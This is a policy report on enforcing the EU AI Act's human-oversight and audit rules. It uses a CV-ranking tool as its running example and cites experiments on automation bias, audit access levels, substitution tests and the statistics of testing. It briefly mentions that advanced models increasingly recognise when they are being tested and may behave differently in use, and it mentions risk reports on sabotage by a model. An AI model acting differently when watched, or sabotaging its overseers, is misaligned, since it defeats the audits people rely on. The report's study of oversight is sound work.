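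Their system covers the period before sale and leaves monitoring during use to separate software. An inspector would want to link the records from both to confirm that the model a firm tested is the one that ranked the nurse. The test file includes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the model's weights, which an inspector could compare with a fingerprint in the log. This works when a company holds the weights, but the software firm in the CV example only sends requests to the laboratory's model, so it can't calculate the fingerprint and would have to rely on the version name the laboratory gives it.

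## Experiments on whether human oversight works

Human oversight is a person's duty and power to monitor, override or stop an AI system. The AI Act relies on it to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has tested and documented a high-risk system. When the hiring rules start in December 2027, the recruiter who reads the CV tool's rankings will be one of the applicant's main protections, but only if they notice the tool's mistakes.

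### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to the provider. The software firm must design its tool so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in oversight measures or by specifying measures for the employer to adopt. The design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
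- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the recruiter personally, so a regulator that found careless reviews would have to pursue the employer or the software firm.

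An inspector can check much of this on paper. The employer can produce the overseer's name, a training certificate and a job description authorizing her to overrule the tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust rankings. An employer could answer them all well and still have recruiters who approve whatever the tool suggests. A certificate doesn't show whether a recruiter would notice that the tool had left a nurse's refresher course out of its summary.

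The law requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 seems to call for a person in each decision, while Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which could come from a supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong. It is difficult to decide how effective that oversight must be.

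### How far people follow wrong advice

In one medical experiment, automation bias affected even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

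*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites another study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Software design also affects how often people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A CV tool that lets users accept a ranking with one click but requires a written explanation for every change would probably discourage corrections in the same way. An inspector could spot this design by using the software for a few minutes.

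### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received money, invested it and chose how much to pay back.

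The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, much as a provider might warn an employer under Article 14.

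The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion (unjustified distrust of a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

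The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. That bias disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they were biased against women. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

Weak advice can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose that in 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, recruiters working without the system would pick 520 women and 480 men. If the system's advice changes only 50 of those choices, all in favour of men, they pick 470 women and 530 men. An inspector who saw how often these recruiters overruled the system might wrongly conclude that oversight was working.

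The team also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own views on fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the system, and they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest that training the overseer may achieve little if the employer's priorities are the problem. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends continuously monitoring results and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

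### The University of Washington experiment

Participants in an American experiment followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped the researchers hide the study's purpose and spot participants who weren't paying attention.

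Each participant first chose without AI. The next three scenarios, in random order, came with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias was based on the behaviour of three real language models. For some participants the bias matched common American stereotypes about race and job status, and for others it ran the opposite way, which made six conditions in total. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were:

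| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the system was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. They resisted slightly when the bias was severe. Even people who rated the system's recommendations as poor or unimportant often shifted towards them.

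However, the four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. A busy person might reasonably use a recommendation to break a tie, and the discrimination is visible only across many such choices. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people would follow a tool that recommended a weak candidate over a strong one.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, which measures how quickly people link ideas, in this case race and social status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% among those who took the test first, but the paper supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first was associated with a rise of about 13% in preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but none of the individual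 comparisons was statistically significant. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by a similar amount. An employer shouldn't be able to satisfy Article 26 by pointing to a test like this.

The 90% and the Joint Research Centre's 55% measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Americans trust AI more than Europeans do. The European participants were professionals, knew which system might discriminate and chose between applicants with visible differences. The American participants had no warning and little basis for choosing among the four qualified men. A regulator can't treat either figure as a general rate of over-reliance and apply it to a particular employer.

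### More encouraging results from 2026

Real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and the recruiter could examine the list or skip it and search by hand.

Kaya and Bogers compared women's and men's chances of being contacted by dividing the women's chance by the men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. Automatically contacting the software's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the software's list, and 0.854 when they examined it and then searched for more candidates. The extra candidates they found by hand were the most balanced group, at 0.876. Recruiters thus seem to have corrected much of the software's imbalance.

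But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to a job's industry and difficulty, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. Jobindex also hid names, photos and gender from recruiters, which many employers don't do. The study doesn't show who got hired, and Kaya works for Jobindex. Still, it covers real vacancies, on a larger scale than a laboratory experiment could.

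A positive result on parole decisions is less convincing. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's supposed bias. Participants' accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 when they also saw the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

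However, participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, close to what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but a repeat with equal numbers would be much better evidence that the chart helps.

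Selection and training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and the experiment didn't measure errors that people miss because the system gives no warning.

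*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that "cognitive forcing", a popular remedy, did not improve physicians' oversight of a faulty diagnostic system. Cognitive forcing requires a physician to make an independent assessment as well as seeing the AI's. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once.

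### What laboratory studies miss

Recruiters at work differ from participants in an experiment in ways that could make oversight better or worse. They can phone an applicant, ask a colleague or return to a file the next day, and they may know from experience that the tool misreads foreign nursing qualifications. At Jobindex, gender balance improved over the study period among recruiters who used the recommendations, perhaps because they learned the software's weaknesses.

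But a recruiter works to a deadline and may get no reward for finding a mistake. Experiments also often include far more errors than a commercial tool would make. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A recruiter whose tool is right 99 times in a row may stop checking, and a half-hour experiment can't measure that.

Field data would help, but employers rarely share it. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the American hiring study, told the University of Washington that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

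### How an overseer can add errors

Most of these experiments test whether people accept bad advice, but rejecting good advice can do just as much damage. Suppose the CV tool makes 1,000 decisions about whom to interview and 50 are wrong. The recruiter corrects 30 of the 50 but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115.

| | Tool alone | After the recruiter's review |
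|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that remain | 50 | 20 |
| New errors from the recruiter | 0 | 95 |
| Total errors | 50 | 115 |

She caught 60% of the tool's mistakes and was wrong about only 10% of its correct decisions, yet errors more than doubled. The reason is that the tool had far more correct decisions for her to spoil. In general, let e be the share of the tool's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

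d × e > f × (1 − e)

Here the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the tool made 200 errors instead, the same recruiter would correct 120 and add 80, leaving 160. Whether her oversight helps therefore depends on the tool's error rate as well as her own accuracy.

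The value of the review depends on how serious the errors are. If the 30 corrections saved qualified applicants from rejection and the 95 new errors only led to unnecessary interviews, the review might still be worthwhile. It would be harder to justify if she wrongly rejected 95 people.

Some evidence of this problem comes from real workplaces. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests, where managers who made more exceptions to the test results tended to make worse hires. This association doesn't prove that the exceptions caused the worse hires, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent overrides as a sign of effective oversight.

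### Whether a regulator could prove automation bias

Regulators would find it difficult to penalise an employer or provider for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, fatigue and poor training. They argue that Article 26's requirement for competence, training and support should also cover awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but an employer could dispute it because Article 26 doesn't use the term.

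Article 14 requires providers only to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, so a software firm might say that one paragraph about it in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that has no effect shouldn't satisfy it. If a court agreed, evidence that overseers relied too much on the tool despite the warning could support a fine.

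The regulator would then have to prove the over-reliance, and one bad decision is rarely enough to do so. A recruiter who agreed with a wrong ranking may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake independently. Psychologists usually demonstrate automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating an employer's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials, workloads and the times recorded in the logs. A record showing that a recruiter spent four seconds on each CV would be useful evidence.

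An expert would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats its tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, so the tool fails this test. But the employer might consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. With such small numbers, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

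Laux and Ruschemeier warn that penalising only automation bias could also lead providers to design tools that push overseers to reject too much advice. The resulting errors would harm the employer and applicants.

Data protection law may sometimes be easier to enforce. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a score, even when a person formally makes it. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, an employer could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulator would have to show that the score determined the outcome, but not what the recruiter was thinking.

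### Checklists and practical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking human oversight before anything goes wrong. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a working stop button. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the auditor can end up approving oversight that doesn't work.

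The alternative is for researchers to test the overseers by watching them use the system for a set time and recording whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and make the right corrections. Researchers could also compare two designs, for example by giving one group of recruiters the tool's score and another the score with an explanation. Such tests produce much better evidence, but they need specialists, and the results may not apply to another employer. An employer might also have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed.

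Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with practical tests, using the tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That would keep costs down, but a well-prepared employer could have a perfect checklist despite poor oversight, and would never face a practical test. Testing some employers at random would help to catch such cases.

They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their strictest version requires the person and the AI together to perform better than either would alone, so errors the overseer introduces count against her. The recruiter in the example would fail that test despite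 catching 60% of the tool's mistakes.

### A required detection rate

A legislature could go further and require overseers to catch, say, 70% of a system's errors. The AI Act sets no such figure. The employer would be the clear duty-holder because it chooses and trains the overseers. The law could require a test before first use and once a year afterwards, which would involve planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many the overseers found.

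Requiring a minimum detection rate is not enough, because a recruiter could catch 100% of the errors by overturning every decision, including all 950 correct ones in the example. The law would also need to limit wrongly overturned decisions, and the right limit would depend on how often the tool is wrong.

Small tests also give imprecise results. If a recruiter finds 30 of 50 planted errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. An employer accused of missing the 70% target could reasonably say that the recruiter had been unlucky. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 errors. Without planted errors, an employer whose tool is wrong 5% of the time would need around 7,400 decisions to reach that number, more than many employers make in a year.

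The employer would have a reason to choose obvious errors and warn staff before the test, so a regulator or standards body would have to write the cases. Someone would also have to remove the fictional applicants before they took interview places from real ones.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as an error. Experimenters can easily plant a summary that omits a qualification or mixes up two applicants, because everyone can agree on the right answer. But there is often no agreed answer to whether a nurse should rank 40th or 60th. And they can't plant unfairness to parents in a single file, because it is a pattern across many applicants.

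Regulators could therefore enforce a fixed detection rate in fields where later evidence shows who was right, such as some areas of medical imaging. In hiring, a more realistic duty would be to run a standard test on factual errors, record both the detection rate and the rate of wrongly overturned decisions, and act on poor results, all of which an inspector could check.

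## Tests of whether outside evaluators can check a deployed system

In an audit, someone other than the operator checks whether a system or organisation meets a stated standard. An auditor of the CV tool might only send it invented CVs, or might also examine the laboratory's model, read the software firm's test reports and interview its engineers. The auditor's access largely determines which breaches the audit can find.

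### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing. It adds "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built a system and uses it. The table applies these terms to the CV tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
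|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | The tool scores a particular CV lower when it includes a career break | Why this happens, and how the tool treats other CVs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the reasons for the answer |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Whether the model can tell that an applicant is a parent | What the company knew and intended |
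| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Whether the firm found the problem and what it did next | How the tool behaves today |

A black-box test can prove that a failure exists by producing an example. But Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can rule out other failures without further assumptions. The company can also prepare for a test it has seen. If it knows which CVs the auditor will send, it can correct those rankings without fixing the underlying fault.

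Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only collect examples if limited to queries. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the model isn't adapting to the user's politics. The same method could check whether the CV tool's model detects that an applicant is a parent, although a successful prediction wouldn't prove that the model uses the information. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

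The software firm that provides the hiring system can't offer white-box access to the model that writes the summaries because it doesn't have the weights. If a law required only that firm to give auditors access, they would get its scoring formula and documents, but only black-box access to the model.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Models trained on the same data, or even with the same procedure, can behave quite differently, so only the finished model gives direct evidence about the system people use. Black-box tests are also fairly cheap, reveal few trade secrets and still work after a developer redesigns the model.

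Documents can still reveal problems that queries miss. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked about the weighting much earlier, but couldn't have predicted the data scientists' finding from the formula alone.

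The two papers' conclusions are closer than their emphasis suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show how to fix a fault. For enforcement, querying the system is a good way to find a breach, and documents help show who was responsible.

Companies' main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak the model or other secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards, such as an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the company's servers without letting anyone copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under legal duties of secrecy. These precedents suggest leaks are manageable, although building an interface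 both flexible and secure enough for this work was still a research problem in 2024.

### Who has to prove what

An audit is rarely conclusive, so the law also has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. The auditor must produce enough evidence to overturn a legal presumption that the firm complies, while the burden falls on the firm if the law presumes that it doesn't.

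Suppose a law lets the CV tool's shortlisting rates for applicants with and without career breaks differ by up to 10 percentage points. An auditor submits 100 CVs of each kind, and the tool shortlists 25 with breaks and 40 without. The measured gap is 15 points, but with samples this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The firm passes if the law presumes compliance, because the true gap may be below 10 points, and fails if the law presumes non-compliance, because the gap may be above 10. With 1,000 CVs of each kind and the same rates, the plausible range would narrow to between 11 and 19 points, and the firm would fail under either rule.

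The presumption also affects how much a firm will cooperate, because a firm presumed compliant gains by supplying as little data as possible, while one that must prove its compliance has a reason to supply plenty. Cen and Alur note that New York City's bias audit rules call for statistically significant results but don't specify the presumption. The omission matters because a significant result can overturn a presumption but never confirm it.

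### A proposal for auditing the largest developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that build the most advanced models. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work for groups that test AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

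| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a system and limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with some access to internal workings, samples of logs, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
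| 3 | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all advanced developers and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the few closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Practice was well behind even the lower levels. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most assessments were one-off. The paper counts only a few examples as level 1. In one of them, METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own model.

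For a regulator, the important difference is between levels 2 and 3. The cheaper audits, at levels 1 and 2, can find mistakes and sloppy procedures, but the auditor has to rely on the company not to deceive them. A level 1 auditor might confirm that the public version of a model refuses to help with cyberattacks but not find out about an internal version that lacks those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it allocates its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained computation could be a sign of an undisclosed model.

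The company being audited usually chooses the auditor and may pay for the audit. The paper recommends that payment never depend on the result, but acknowledges that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope to be hired again. It would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require a gap between working for a developer and auditing it. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

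Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for advanced AI developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to keep each one's share down to 10%, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has at most ten such developers. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, or a public fund could pay them out of a levy on developers. The levy seems better because an auditor's income would not depend on any one developer's goodwill.

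### Whether the auditor tested the system in use

Even an honest and independent auditor can test the wrong system, because a supplier that sells access to a model could send some requests to a cheaper one and charge for the original. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a test for such substitution must rarely flag an honest supplier, rarely miss a dishonest one, and keep working when the supplier tries to evade it.

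Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the advertised model. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the supplier 200 ordinary prompts and saves the answers.
2. The auditor runs the advertised model separately and calculates how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. The auditor adjusts the assumed "temperature", which controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words, until the answers as a group look typical. This removes much of the effect of honest differences in settings.
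4. The auditor counts the answers that still look very improbable. If there are too many, the supplier fails.

Each answer's score is:

score = (its improbability − the improbability the model would expect) / standard deviation

The test counts scores above 3. Mei and colleagues set the limit on this count by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing a number high enough to cover all of them. For long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5 out of 200.

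They collected 143,955 responses, including answers from 26 suppliers with no sign of unusual settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any of these suppliers was 6.9%, and most were far below 1%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed answers from a substitute into answers from the advertised model. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B when a substitute wrote 10% of the answers:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
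|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a switch to a quite different model but unreliable when the substitute is closely related to the original. Each audit costs less than $0.16 in fees. But the researchers built the mixtures themselves, so no supplier was trying to avoid detection. A supplier can also fail the test without committing fraud. One supplier discloses that it adds its own hidden instructions to each request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A regulator could use a failure as a reason to demand records, but would need more evidence before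 imposing a fine.

The test wouldn't work for the CV tool if the laboratory kept its weights private, because the auditor would have no copy of the model to compare and would need the laboratory's help. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they examine and check whether the deployed model matches it. As a simpler precaution, the auditor could buy an ordinary customer account without telling the software firm, submit the same CVs through it and check whether the rankings match those from the official test account.

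### Changes after the test

A correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues call these changes "configuration drift" and point out that they can happen while the model stays the same. A company may alter the standing instructions to the model, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. For example, if the software firm told the model to keep its CV summaries under 100 words, the summaries might start to leave out refresher courses.

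Outsiders may not notice even a change of version. The 0% in the table shows how closely one release can resemble the next in ordinary text. When Mei and colleagues had the old release write a quarter of the long answers, the test caught at most 7% of cases. They didn't test a complete switch to the old version. That might be easier to detect because more answers would be unusual, or harder because the temperature adjustment could remove a difference that affected every answer.

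Brundage and colleagues would deal with drift by matching the timing of checks to how fast things change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor settings continuously. A certificate would list the model version and settings it covered, and would lapse or be downgraded when any of them changed materially. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate when a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

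This would clearly improve on an annual report, but the word "materially" is still a problem. The paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new assessment. A company that updates its product every week will want a high threshold. Regulators could reduce the argument by requiring a log entry for every change, however small, and a rerun of a fixed set of test cases after each one. The auditor could then see which changes altered the results.

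### One run overstates reliability

A language model's answers vary between runs, so a single run shows only part of how it behaves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models handle tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The test has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and related versions, those models' scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

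Simple arithmetic can account for much of such a drop. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and ten in a row about 74%.

The researchers deliberately kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed on in earlier trials, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors are less relevant to a tool that reads typed CVs, though they could matter for scanned ones.

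The distinction between random and persistent errors matters for the CV tool. Suppose the tool misreads 3% of CVs, or 9 in a batch of 300. If the errors are random, a second run would mostly misread different CVs, and a nurse could lose an interview because of which run the employer used. If the errors are persistent, the same nine applicants would be affected every time. A single run would show the same 3% error rate in both cases. An auditor can tell them apart by submitting each CV several times, along with versions that change only the order of the sections or the wording of a heading.

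### What 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out

Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a system fails at a rate p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a perfect result only 5% of the time. For 10,000 tests:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

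A system with no failures in 10,000 tests could still fail 0.03% of the time, or about 300 times in a million decisions. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free tests gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could be.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
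| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

A single failure in 10,000 tests would raise the highest plausible number from about 300 in a million to about 470.

The limits are much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the test CVs include a long career break, 10,000 tests contain only 200 of them, and a perfect result would still allow a failure rate of 1.5% for those applicants. An auditor who cares about these applicants should include more of their CVs. Checks after an update have the same problem. If the software firm changes its tool every week and reruns 300 cases each time, a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1%, because the earlier tests used a different version.

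The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that the system behaves the same way on both. The most advanced models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Test cases also stop resembling real ones when someone is deliberately looking for a weakness. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be so unusual that 10,000 random tests would miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

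Running more queries reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative test representative. Records of real decisions help because they show the cases the tool receives. White-box methods can help find unusual inputs that random sampling would probably miss.

### Too many cases for the auditor

Auditors also have limited time. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated this problem with an AI system that allocated scarce hospital beds after a disaster. Arslan created 2,304 pairs of simulated patients who differed only in one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality or religion, and counted any difference in outcome within a pair as bias.

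In half of the simulations, a single AI agent assessed the patients, allocated beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, nine agents divided the work, including two separate auditors. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Dividing the work did not measurably change the rate of bias, which occurred in 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine.

The share of biased outcomes that nobody caught rose from 18.4% to 43.8% when the separate auditors could do only one review in each round of the simulation. They reviewed all the biased cases with unlimited capacity but only 65.6% under the limit. Among the cases they reviewed, they caught 81.6% of the bias with unlimited capacity and 85.7% under the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

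Arslan then had the overloaded auditors review the riskiest cases first, which were those where the system had refused a patient a bed or mentioned a protected attribute in its reasons. Coverage recovered to 91.7% without extra capacity. The share of bias caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

These percentages are consistent with a small sample of 32 biased pairs in the overloaded condition, of which the auditors reviewed 21 and caught 18. Part of the result follows from the design, because an auditor who can do only one review per round must miss some cases when several arrive together.

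A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and which part of a process causes a loss, but not how large the loss would be in a real agency. It is a particularly weak guide to human judgement, because a language model doesn't get tired or worry about a deadline. Research on accountants under time pressure had originally led Arslan to expect judgement to get worse, and the simulation gives little reason to think that human auditors' judgement would not.

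The risk-first rule may also be less useful in hiring. Most applicants are rejected, so reviewing rejections first would barely shorten the queue, and a biased tool's stated reasons may not include parenthood. An inspector might do better to start with strong applicants who scored just below the cut-off, and add a random sample so that employers can't predict which files will be reviewed. The inspector should also publish the share of cases reviewed, because three problems found in 50 decisions mean something very different from three found in 50,000.

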